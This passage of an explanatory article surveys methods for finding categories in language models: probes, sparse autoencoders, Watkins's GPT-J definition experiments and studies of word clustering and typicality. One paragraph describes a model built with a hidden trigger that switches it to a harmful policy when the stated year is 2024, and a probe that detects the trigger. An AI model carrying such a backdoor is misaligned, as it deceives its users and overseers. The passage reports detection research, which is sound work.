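# Finding the categories a language model uses: single-word probes and analysis in context

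## What it means for a language model to use a category

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To predict well, it has to treat many different texts alike in some respect. For example, a sentence about a sparrow and a sentence about a heron can continue in some of the same ways. A category is a group whose members the model treats alike in this way, and a concept is the internal representation the model uses to recognise or apply the category.

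Researchers can look for the categories a model uses by testing it on single words and short questions, or by studying what it does over whole passages, conversations and tasks. The two methods do not always give the same results. A model may sort words neatly by a category in a test but not use that category when it drafts a report, and some categories appear only once a conversation is well under way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts and need not match anything people have a word for. A search that starts from a list of English words could miss such a concept.

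### From tokens to activations

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It stores a fixed list of numbers, called the token embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about mortgages as in one about a river, because the model has not yet taken the neighbouring words into account.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 of them and works with lists of 4,096 numbers. In each layer a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a second component transforms the result at each position separately. Both add their output to what was already there, so that (leaving out some rescaling)

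activation at layer ℓ = token embedding + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

The activation at "bank" can therefore differ between a sentence about a mortgage and one about a river, even though the embedding is the same in both. The activation at the last token of a long passage can carry information about the whole passage.

### Reading a category out of activations

The commonest tool for finding a category in activations is the linear probe. A researcher collects texts with and without the category, runs them through the model, records an activation h for each text, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that

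score = w·h + b

comes out positive when the category is present and negative when it is absent. The expression w·h means multiplying each number in the activation by its own weight and adding up the results. The model itself does not change. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built such probes for the concept of ambition from 11,854 short texts in matched pairs ("I aim to reach a million followers this year" against "I need the followers to see this"). Reading only the last token of each text in Llama-3-8B, the probe was close to the 50% expected from guessing at the embedding layer, where it had nothing but that one token to go on, and reached 91% at layer 15. Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) recounts, the worry is that a more elaborate classifier would work out the category for itself from raw material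 that the model never puts to that use.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the researcher does not choose the category. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where nearly all the strengths f are zero for any given activation. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Only after training does somebody, often another language model, look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "legal disclaimers". Abdelwahab and colleagues object that nobody can specify in advance which concepts will get a feature, and that training one SAE takes more than a billion examples. The compensation is that an SAE can turn up a category that nobody thought to look for. Its label is still an interpretation, and it depends on which texts the labeller looked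 at.

### Decodable, applied on request, habitually used

Someone who says that a model "has" a category may be making any of these claims:

- A researcher can decode the category from the model's activations.
- The model can apply the category when a prompt asks it to.
- The model uses the category habitually, meaning that the category affects its processing or output regularly across its ordinary tasks.

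Decoding information from a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it, though people often infer the second from the first. Later layers may never use the information, which could be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues mention. Yetman (2025), in the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory, though nobody uses that information to navigate. A probe can also pick up a property related to the category it was meant to find. In an experiment that Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements in an early LLaMA model. The probes worked well until the experimenters negated the statements, when accuracy collapsed, in some cases to below chance. The probes had found something that matched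 truth in the training sentences but not in the negated ones.

Decoding is still useful, and for some purposes it is enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model built to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to switch to a hidden harmful policy when the year was 2024. The experimenters took the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. Projecting new activations onto that difference ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Such a detector can warn of harmful behavior without identifying the information the model acts on.

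Seeing a model apply a category on request does not establish how it does so. Yetman gives the example of a driver who picks up her children from school, starting from somewhere new. She may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an earlier language model, often judged that one sentence followed from another because the two shared their words. This shortcut gives the right answers on common test sets, so a researcher who saw only the score would credit the model with a grasp of logical consequence. The request also supplies the category, which is a problem for anyone studying a model's habits. A model that correctly answers "Is this speaker ambitious?" has met the word "ambitious" in the question, so its answer does not show whether ambition would have made any difference if nobody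 had mentioned it.

Using a category habitually requires more than representing it. Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. An earlier account by Harding is similar but ties use to one particular task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city, not only the trip under study. On this point Yetman's account is closer to what people usually mean by a habit. But its conditions still fall short of habitual use, because "robust" describes what the system would do in possible situations, including ones that never arise. A category could meet all four conditions and be used in only one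 of ten thousand conversations. How often the model uses it in ordinary work is a separate empirical question. So is whether it plays a causal role, and testing that usually requires an intervention, such as changing part of an activation or one detail of the input to see whether the output changes.

A weak probe result is poor evidence that a model lacks a category, since the model may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. A model could also depend on a category without being able to name it when asked, particularly if the category has no name.

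### Three meanings of "token-level"

Critics of word-based tests often call them "token-level", which can mean three things. The model's input may be an isolated stimulus, such as one word with no surrounding text. The researcher may use a single-position readout, which takes the activation at one token and ignores the rest. Or the method may be limited to single-token labels, so that it can only express a concept as one entry in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens, which converts an activation into the vocabulary entries that score highest, is limited to single-token labels no matter how long the input is.

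A method can be token-level in one of these respects and contextual in another. Abdelwahab and colleagues applied their ambition probe to 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which ambition appeared only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. They read one position at a time, at layer 13. Averaged over the stories, the probe's output rose above the threshold in the linking sentences and fell back below it afterwards. The probe could follow the concept through a story while reading single positions because each activation already carried information from the preceding text.

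They also tried a running average over all positions so far, but it lost the pattern because most of the tokens in a story had nothing to do with ambition and diluted the few that did. Averaging over many tokens works better when the category describes the whole passage, as genre does. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, averaged the activations of Mistral-7B over chunks roughly the length of a paragraph and trained simple classifiers to recognise the genre. The best classifier reached a macro F1 score (which weights every genre equally, with 1 being perfect) of 0.98 on five genres of machine-written text and 0.71 on eight genres of web text. In both cases it beat the same classifiers applied to a copy of the model with random weights.

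| Method | What the model reads | Where researchers measure | How they name the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the meaning of one word | One word and a short question | The written answer | Free text |
| Logit lens | Text of any length | One position | Vocabulary entries |
| Ambition probe on stories (Abdelwahab and colleagues) | Up to 32 sentences | One position at a time | A definition fixed in advance |
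| Genre classifiers (Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues) | A chunk of text | The average over all positions | A list of genres fixed in advance |

An objection to a method in one column may not apply to methods in the others. For example, the objection that a single word is a poor stimulus does not apply to reading a single position at the end of a long conversation.

### Categories without a standing word

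The limits of single-word labels are easiest to see in people. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied what he called ad hoc categories, which people put together to serve a goal. His best-known example is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, defined them as categories that most people do not usually think of and that cut across the clusters of shared traits that make birds or furniture look like natural groups. A dog, for example, has far more in common with other mammals than with a stereo.

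In one of Barsalou's experiments, 24 students looked at sets of four items and tried to name the category each set belonged to. Half of them first read a short story that gave the items a purpose. One set was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. The matching story was about a man on the run from the Mafia. The students rated how easily they had found each category on a scale from 1 to 7, and judges assessed how closely their labels agreed.

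| | Without a story | With a story |
|---|---|---|
| Ease, ad hoc categories | 4.29 | 6.33 |
| Ease, common categories such as fruit | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Agreement on labels, ad hoc categories (1 = complete) | 0.59 | 0.90 |

When twelve students labelled an ad hoc set without the story, their labels fell on average into almost six different categories, compared with slightly more than two when students had the story. The story made no difference to how easily they recognised fruit, birds and sports. A test that presented the items alone would therefore have found the common categories and largely missed the ad hoc ones, even though students given the story had no trouble with them.

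In another experiment, people agreed about which members were typical at least as well for ad hoc categories as for common ones (average correlations between raters of 0.56 and 0.50), so the ad hoc categories were not vague or unreal. They lacked a settled place in memory, but practice can give them one. Barsalou reports early work with Brian Ross in which a week of repeated use made ad hoc categories behave like common ones on a memory test. Someone who holds several garage sales may become very familiar with the category "things to sell at a garage sale" without ever having a single word for it.

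This evidence covers only American undergraduates and a handful of categories that Barsalou picked by intuition, and he claimed only that such categories exist. It gives a clear case in which having a word for a category, being able to produce the category on demand and using it habitually are different things. In the same case, the bare-item test fails for a reason unrelated to the quality of the items. The evidence does not establish that language models build categories in the same way.

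### Twenty weak cues

Context can also matter for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a category applies to 10% of texts, and a text may contain up to twenty cues, each 1.3 times as likely to appear when the category applies as when it does not. The odds that the category applies start at 1 to 9, and each cue that appears multiplies them by 1.3.

| Cues seen | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
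| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 9 | 1.18 | 54% |
| 20 | 21.1 | 95% |

A researcher who tested the cues one at a time would get twenty results of 13% and might reasonably dismiss each as noise, even though the twenty cues together nearly settle the question. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. The log odds start at −2.20, each cue adds 0.26, and twenty cues bring the total to 3.05. The linear probe's score has the same form, with the constant b in place of the starting log odds and the weighted sum in place of the cues.

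Something close to this happened in the ambition experiment. One token embedding, the last in the text, gave the probe almost nothing to work with. When Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the tokens instead, still before any layer had processed them, accuracy was 87%. A linear score of an average is just the average of the separate scores, so each token was in effect casting a small vote of its own, and no understanding of word order or grammar came into it. (Some of the 87% may reflect quirks of the language model that wrote the examples, a risk that they acknowledge.)

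The calculation assumes that the cues are independent: given whether the category applies, seeing one cue makes no other cue more or less likely. This is seldom true of real text. Twenty words from a description of one job interview, for example, overlap as evidence about the applicant's ambition. If all twenty cues repeated one underlying fact, the correct probability would remain at 13%, and if they fell into five groups of four with one fact behind each group, it would be 29%. Treating the cues as independent would give 95% in both cases. The calculation can also err in the other direction, because some words are weak evidence alone but strong evidence in combination. "Not" is almost no evidence about ambition by itself, but it can reverse the meaning of the words beside it, and adding up the evidence from each word separately cannot capture that effect.

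## Asking a model to define a single token

An isolated probe can be as small as one token and a request for its meaning. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Matthew Watkins (mwatkins, 2023) also asked GPT-J to define points that do not correspond to any token. GPT-J, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2021, is a base model, meaning that it only continues text and has had no further training as an assistant. It is now several generations old, but the experiments are still useful here because GPT-J gave fluent and repetitive answers about a few categories, and it is hard to tell whether it used any of those categories for anything else.

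### Putting a chosen vector in place of a word

GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, and the embedding of each is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. About 95% of the tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 units from the centroid, which is the average of all these points. The rest of the space is almost entirely empty. No written text can give the model an input from there, but a researcher can do so by overwriting an entry in the model's table of embeddings.

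Watkins discovered this by accident while testing whether GPT-J still understood the word "hatred" after he subtracted a direction that encodes a word's first letter from its embedding. When he subtracted just enough to cancel the letter, GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. At forty times that amount, the definition became "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Moving tokens in random directions produced similar definitions, so the first-letter direction was not the cause. The definitions seemed to depend on the distance from the centroid.

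He then surveyed the space systematically, using vectors of the form

vector = centroid + r × (a random direction of length 1).

He chose 112 distances r, from 0.018 to 22,026, and drew 100 vectors at each. He put each vector in place of the missing word in "A typical definition of '…' is" and let GPT-J continue. That makes 11,200 definitions, though one caption in the post mentions 6,000. He read the results, listed words for each theme he noticed, and counted the definitions that contained them.

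| Distance from the centroid | What GPT-J typically gave |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | Members of groups and organisations |
| About 1, where the real tokens lie | Group membership, with some authority, states of being and being able to do something |
| 2 to 200 | Small things, often round, flat or pointed; holes; metal, cloth, stone and wood; religious groups and royalty |
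| Beyond 500 | Members of a group with some common characteristic |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the zone where real tokens lie, and hardly any mentioned modern technology. Watkins wrote that he had no idea what this meant, but he tentatively described it as a "primitive ontology" arranged in layers around the centroid, or a "stratified ontology" for short. He later explained that by "ontology" he meant a structure of concepts within a domain, organised by the relationships between them.

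Watkins took the themes and word lists from the same definitions he then counted, so the counts cannot confirm that he picked the right themes. Some of the lists also look too broad. The royalty list includes "king", and he seems to have searched for strings of letters rather than whole words, since he put spaces around "sin", presumably to exclude words like "using". If so, a definition containing "making" or "striking" would have counted towards royalty.

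Dmitry Vaintrob and a user called leogao also corrected the geometry in comments under the post. They pointed out that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a cloud of random points looks like a thin shell from wherever one measures. This happens because the squared distance is a sum of thousands of separate terms whose variations mostly cancel. Leogao demonstrated the effect with 10,000 random points. Watkins accepted that the shell of tokens was therefore not something GPT-J had learned. The correction doesn't affect the finding that definitions change with distance, since that finding concerns GPT-J's answers and not where the tokens lie.

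The same geometry makes the inputs less like real tokens than their distances suggest. A random direction is almost at right angles to that of any given token, so a random point at distance 1 lies about √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 away from each token. Watkins measured an average distance of 1.42 between pairs of real tokens. So even the samples taken at the tokens' own distance were no closer to a word than unrelated words are to each other. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by clustering the embeddings of real words.

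### How a real word fades into a generic one

In a follow-up experiment, *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins (2024) started with ten real-word tokens that GPT-J could define, including "broccoli", "Laos" and "purple". He moved each along the straight line from the centroid through its embedding, asked GPT-J for a definition at each step, and always took the most probable continuation.

The embedding of "broccoli" lies about 1 unit from the centroid. GPT-J still described a vegetable or plant at distances from 0.53 to 145 units in the same direction, so over this very wide range the definition depended mostly on direction. Just below 0.53, the definition changed abruptly to a member of the British Royal Family, and below 0.5 to members and non-members of groups. Just above 145, it became a member of a group with common attitudes and beliefs.

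"Laos" gives a better view of what happens at the edge:

| Distance | Definition of "Laos" |
|---|---|
| 88 to 118 | A country in Southeast Asia |
| 124 | A member of the Communist Party of Laos |
| 129 to 200 | A member of the Communist Party of the Lao People's Democratic Republic |
| 205 to 226 | A member of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union |
| 231 to 400 | A member of a group with a common interest or activity |

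Here GPT-J seems to have fitted the remaining information about "Laos" into a stock phrase, "a person who is a member of …", and completed the phrase with generalities when no information was left. "Purple" followed the same pattern, passing through a group with "a distinctive color, pattern, or other physical feature". This is some evidence against a map of concepts in which group membership has its own region. It fits better with GPT-J falling back on a stock phrase as information about the word runs out. But "transistor" and "radio" switched to the generic definition with no visible transition.

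### Sixteen models and an empty pair of quotation marks

In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins repeated the survey on sixteen base models, using 50 random points at each of a range of distances. The models were GPT-J, two sizes of GPT-2, seven sizes of Pythia, four versions of OpenLLaMa, Mistral 7b and StableLM 3b. Group membership was by far the most common theme, but some very specific answers also recurred across models. Eight models used exactly the same words to define at least one random point as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and nine gave "a person who is not a member of the clergy".

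The layers varied more between models than the themes did. Far from the centroid, most models gave definitions about group membership, as GPT-J had, but both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense and stray typography. The sixteen models are also not independent confirmations, because GPT-J and all the Pythia models were trained on versions of the same public text collection, the Pile.

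In the more informative test in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, Watkins gave the models the same request with nothing between the quotation marks and no altered embeddings. GPT-J's definition was a person in a group who share a characteristic or trait. Pythia 2.8b and 12b both gave the answer about the Latter-day Saints. A colleague with access to the base version of GPT-4 got "a person who is not a member of the clergy", and at higher temperatures, which make less likely words more probable, also got definitions about small round pieces of metal and objects with a hole through them.

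Watkins wrote that GPT-4 base behaved like someone "guessing the definition of a word they can't see or hear". He had expected a definition of emptiness or silence.

### A default entry for an unknown word

That description suggests a simpler explanation than an ontology. A base model continues text the way its training text would have continued. Given the opening of a dictionary entry, it writes the rest, even if it cannot identify the headword. It then produces the most likely definition across all headwords, and "a person who …" is a reasonable start. If this explanation is right, the answers reflect dictionary entries and similar text, and need not show how the model sorts people and objects when it processes a news report.

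Some evidence supports this account. GPT-3's vocabulary contained a few tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " davidjl", that hardly ever appeared in its training text, so it had little chance to learn what they meant. Watkins reported that it defined the first as a person outside the dominant culture and the second as "A person who is not a Jew". Different training text also produced a different default. When a commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* gave the empty-string request to cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on machine-written text, it answered "the set of all functions from X to Y".

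Image generators behave similarly. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) looked for prompts that were absent or rare in the training data, because these were the most likely to produce a stock picture. People would not interpret that picture as the generator's definition of the unknown word.

The default account can also explain self-contradictory definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing", which several models produced. One commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* suggested that the model starts with a common pattern, "a thing that is not ...", then attends to the headword to fill the gap, and repeats the noun it has just written because the headword provides no information. The commenter predicted, among other things, that a model prevented from attending to the first noun would fill the gap with something sensible, such as "a person who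 is not a librarian". Testing this would take fairly little effort, but nobody in the discussion reported a result.

The default account explains the oddly specific answers less well. Watkins objected that communist parties dominated the definitions that named a party, while Democrats and Republicans never appeared, though American politics must take up far more of the training text. The same objection applies to the Church of England, which appeared far more often than the Roman Catholic Church. But the relevant frequency is how often a name follows "a member of the", which can be quite different from how much text there is about it. Another commenter noted that "member of the Communist Party" was a notorious phrase of the McCarthy era, and that since 2018 the Latter-day Saints have asked people to call them members of the church under its full name. The Latter-day Saints' request cannot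 fully explain the result, because GPT-2 gave the same answer and its training text stops in 2017. The preference for small round objects remains unexplained.

### Layer normalisation

Several readers suspected that the altered embeddings were upsetting a step called layer normalisation. Before each component of GPT-J reads an activation h, the model rescales it to a standard size:

normalised h = (h − mean of its entries) ÷ (standard deviation of its entries),

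followed by some learned adjustments. A very long vector therefore does not reach the components as a very long vector. It arrives at the usual size, with everything else in the activation shrunk to make room.

In a comment on *Mapping the semantic void II*, a user called jacob_drori suggested how very long embeddings might lead to generic definitions, though he stressed that he had not checked the idea. In his explanation, an early layer adds a marker to the activation meaning "this is the word to define", and a later layer uses the marker to locate the meaning it should fetch. An ordinary embedding in GPT-J is about 2 units long, so a marker of length 1 at right angles to it would be about 45% of the length of the total. With an embedding 1,000 units long, the figure would be 0.1%. The later layer would then fail to detect the marker, and the model would fall back on a generic answer.

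The mechanism is plausible for the outer distances, but it can't do much near the centroid. The centroid is 1.7 units from zero, nearly as far as an ordinary token is, so normalisation has little to correct. A vector near the centroid lacks the part that distinguishes one word from another.

Watkins replied with the empty-string test. The request consists of eight ordinary tokens with ordinary embeddings, yet it produces the same kinds of definition, which he thinks rules out any central role for layer normalisation. The test does show that abnormal vectors are not necessary to get these answers. But normalisation could still play a part when the vectors are abnormal, because two different causes can leave the model with a definition to write and no word to define. Drori's account, in which the model is trying to define a token that isn't there, predicts this resemblance.

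The reply also weakens the original interpretation. When the quotation marks are empty, the prompt contains no chosen vector at any distance from the centroid. If it still brings out the themes of non-members, the clergy and small round things, those themes don't depend on a position in embedding space, and there is less reason to read them as a map of it.

### Wording and temperature

In the appendix to *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins tested two other wordings of his request, each 50 times at 18 distances. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", the definitions about group members near the centroid disappeared. At a distance of 0.1, about 90% of the definitions were "'to be' or 'to become'", and the rest were close variants. Naming the Oxford English Dictionary instead gave "'to be' or 'to have'" 95% of the time. The word "means" probably leads the model to define a verb, while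 "a typical definition" leads it to define a noun. The most striking theme at the centre of the supposed ontology therefore depended on the wording of the request.

The different wordings produced much more similar definitions at larger distances. From a distance of about 1.5, the definitions again described clergy, small objects and pieces of cloth, sometimes in almost the same words. At 10,000, more than three quarters of the definitions under the first rewording were about members of something. This supports a stable tendency in GPT-J, but all the wordings ask for a dictionary definition, so a stable tendency in how the model writes dictionary entries would produce the same agreement.

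GPT-4 base was sensitive to smaller changes. Eleven wordings of the empty-string request produced the clergy answer every time, but *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* also reports that changing "According to the dictionary" to "According to my dictionary" changed the answer from the clergy to making a hole in something. When Watkins supplied the opening "a person who is not a member of the Church", over 30% of the continuations named the Latter-day Saints if the empty string was in double quotation marks, and none did if it was in single ones.

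In a comment on the first post, a reader called Beige suggested that asking for a definition might itself produce such basic concepts, and proposed putting the vector into a story instead, as something a character sees or as a character's name. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) had already used a similar method that doesn't ask for a definition, though it starts from a known meaning. It constructed a vector to stand in for a particular word in a particular sentence, shifted the vector in ten random directions, and recorded which words BERT then predicted for a blank. The predictions suggested that regions of the vector space matched distinct senses of a word.

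At temperature 0, a model always writes the most probable next token. A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* argued that this tends to produce long phrases in which each word is an obvious successor to the last, but the phrase as a whole is unlikely. For example, if a definition takes eight choices and the most probable option has a 50% chance each time, the model would produce that exact definition in 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of samples at temperature 1, but in every sample at temperature 0. A hundred similar inputs can therefore produce a hundred identical definitions even if the category isn't at all prominent in the model.

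The objection does not undermine all of the findings. Watkins also charted the most probable branches for the centroid and the empty string, and these favoured the general pattern of an instance of a class. With GPT-4 base at a temperature of 0.33, he usually saw only a handful of definitions about holes in any batch of 100. The commenter proposed sampling at temperature 1.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sampled 50 continuations at temperature 1 from vague prompts such as "Think of a food", using a base model and its instruction-trained counterpart. The base model's answers covered more topics than the instruction-trained model's in every domain tested. One definition from a base model is therefore a poor summary of what it might have written, and Watkins's results should not be applied to chat models without new tests.

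### What evidence from ordinary text would look like

To show that these themes organise a model's ordinary processing, one would have to show that they affect its predictions when nobody has asked for a definition. If a model groups coins, seeds, beads and buttons together as small round things, then information about the beads in a story should affect its predictions about the buttons more than its predictions about objects that are equally familiar and equally related in other ways. For group membership, one could look for the activation pattern behind the generic definitions while the model processes letters, news and court reports. If removing that pattern changed the model's predictions about who belongs to which group, and removing a random pattern of the same size did not, then the model would be using the category, though one would still have to count how often.

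No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Watkins's themes in this way. In the closest recent work, *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) studied what models write about when a prompt gives them no topic. They collected 256,000 texts from sixteen newer models, using openings such as "Actually," and a temperature of 1. The most common subjects differed between model families. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%, while Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. Religion, which was prominent in Watkins's definitions, made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's.

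These are topics in running text, not definitions, so they neither confirm nor refute what Watkins saw. They do show that what a model writes by default may reveal little about the categories it uses. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of the four families, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Watkins later used definitions to label the features of sparse autoencoders. When generic answers got in the way, he liked the idea of sampling a huge number of points, ranking the outputs by frequency and filtering out the most common ones.

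## Everyday categories in word vectors and in the model's inferences

Watkins asked GPT-J to define vectors that did not belong to any word. The stored embeddings of real words are a better place to look for everyday categories such as birds, tools and furniture, because training has shaped them. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Jumbly Grindrod and Peter Grindrod sorted all 50,265 token embeddings from RoBERTa-base, a 2019 relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. They used only the embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers, and ran no text through the model.

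Their method, k-means, starts with 200 points in the embedding space. It assigns each token to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its tokens, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing. The researchers chose the number 200, and the method puts every token in exactly one cluster.

### What the clusters contain

The Grindrods set aside 74 clusters, which mostly held symbols, fragments of words or variants of a single word. They listed 67 as clear cases of grouping by meaning, including these:

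| Their label | The five tokens nearest the centre |
|---|---|
| Animals | animals, birds, cats, dogs, dog |
| Tools and construction parts | blade, knife, rope, sewing, handle |
| Food | foods, food, delicious, beer, snacks |
| Colours and flavours | orange, chocolate, wooden, purple, tomato |
| Medical terms | medications, medication, pharmaceutical, chemicals, bacteria |

These clusters are only partly categories in the everyday sense, since "delicious" appears among the foods and "sewing" among the tools. Some clusters hold things of one kind, and others hold words that share a theme, such as medicine. Capitalisation also matters, as "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Green" are in a different cluster from the lower-case colours. Neither birds nor furniture has its own cluster in the list, but with an average of about 250 tokens per cluster, that may only mean that the division was too coarse.

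People can easily see a theme in almost any list of words, so the Grindrods added a statistical test. They used published ratings of how pleasant people find words to compare each cluster with all the rated words in the vocabulary. In a cluster they had labelled "negative terms", 79% of the 340 rated words scored below 4 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 18% of rated words in the whole vocabulary. None of 100,000 random sets of the same size had a distribution nearly as unlikely as this cluster's.

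By the same test, 27 clusters were unusual in pleasantness, 60 in how concrete their words are, and 36 in the age at which people learn them. In total, 73 clusters stood out on at least one of five measures. These results do not show that words cluster together because of their pleasantness or concreteness. The medical cluster, for example, stood out for taboo, probably because it contains words like "cancer".

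These results are strong evidence against the idea that token embeddings are placeholders that get all their meaning later. The Grindrods go further and conclude that models need this store of word meanings to understand text. That is plausible, since training changes an embedding only according to how it affects the model's predictions. But they didn't test this by altering embeddings, so the experiment can't show which of the 67 groupings, if any, the later layers use.

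### Robins, penguins and the choice of vector

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A model could therefore separate a category's members from non-members correctly and still not match people's judgments of which members are typical.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested both in more than 40 models. They used 1,049 items from three classic psychology studies, in which people had rated how well items such as "chair" fit categories such as furniture. For each word, they looked at the token embedding, as in the RoBERTa experiment, and at the activation in each hidden layer, averaged over the word's tokens, when the model read a sentence of the form "This is a robin."

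To compare category boundaries, they ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories, and scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They report an average of about 0.45 for token embeddings and about 0.55 for the best hidden layer, so most of the agreement was already present in the embeddings, before any layer had processed them. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

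The size of the agreement is uncertain, though. An appendix table gives much lower scores for token embeddings: 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large, depending on the dataset, and 0.02 to 0.04 for Llama-3-8B. These scores are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45.

Shani and colleagues measured typicality with the cosine between two words' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Word-association tests for social bias also use it. If "robin" has a higher cosine with "bird" than "penguin" does, the vectors match people's judgment that a robin is the more typical bird. The researchers then correlated the models' rankings with the human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

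The correlations were weak. Most of the models that write text from left to right (such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen) scored below 0.15 with their token embeddings. Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word one vector, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The hidden layers that were best at separating categories were usually worse at typicality. BERT-large fell from 0.38 to −0.12 on the smallest dataset, which has only 48 items. This may be because a layer that places all birds close together leaves little difference between a robin and a penguin for cosine similarity to measure.

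It is not entirely clear what these numbers measure. The text describes comparing each item with the name of its category, but the table captions describe comparing each item with the centre of its cluster. These comparisons can give different results, because the vector for "bird" may lie some way from the centre of the vectors for individual birds.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

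cost = information needed to specify the categories + average squared distance of each item from the centre of its category,

and find that the models' clusters cost less than the human categories. But k-means works by reducing exactly that squared distance. The human categories have no vectors of their own, so the researchers presumably had to measure their spread in the models' vectors as well. Clusters fitted to those vectors will then nearly always look tidier than categories that people made for other reasons, so the result may owe more to the scoring than to any difference between models and minds.

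Asking models for an example gives a very different picture of typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word examples of categories from 105 models. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers. For fruit, 14% of people said orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange. The comparison is loose, because the people listed as many examples as they could and the models gave just one. Still, models that give the same standard example this often favor some members of a category over others, even if the cosine between word vectors barely reflects it. This could partly be due to how common the words are.

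### An older study with the same model and six probes

BERT dates from 2018 and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows most clearly how much the results depend on the probe. In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) extracted typicality from one BERT model in different ways. The table gives each measure's correlation with ratings by young adults in Britain and with Rosch's American ratings. The first two rows do not involve BERT and are included for comparison.

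| Source of the typicality score | British ratings | American ratings |
|---|---|---|
| How often the word occurs | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec cosine | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Probability of "robin" in place of "bird" in Wikipedia sentences | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Probability of "robin" in "A … is a bird" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cosine between vectors averaged over many sentences | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Cosine between the closest pair of usage clusters | 0.47 | 0.39 |

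For the last row, Renner and colleagues collected BERT's activations for the word and for the category name in many Wikipedia sentences. They clustered each set, so that different uses of a word could have different vectors, then took the highest cosine between any use of the word and any use of the category name. BERT appears to know much less about birds when tested with the third row's method than with the last row's.

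None of the correlations is close to 1, but even the British and American rankings had an average correlation of only 0.66 on the items that the two sets of ratings share. So 0.47 is a better result than it first appears, though it is slightly inflated because the table shows whichever layer did best on the ratings themselves.

Renner and colleagues attribute the gain from clustering to words with several senses. The largest gain, 0.2, was for "tools", their most ambiguous category name. However, they found no clear trend for ambiguous category members, so the explanation is not settled. Shani and colleagues argue that ambiguity is too rare to matter in their own data. But their median word has two dictionary senses, so at least half of the words have a second sense that could affect the vector.

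### Chicken as an animal and as food

Take "chicken". *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) used a pair of sentences in which one chicken tastes as if somebody had marinated it and another pecks at food pellets. Suppose that the animal sense is a vector a and the food sense a vector f, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A single vector that has to serve for both might be their average:

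m = (a + f) ÷ 2.

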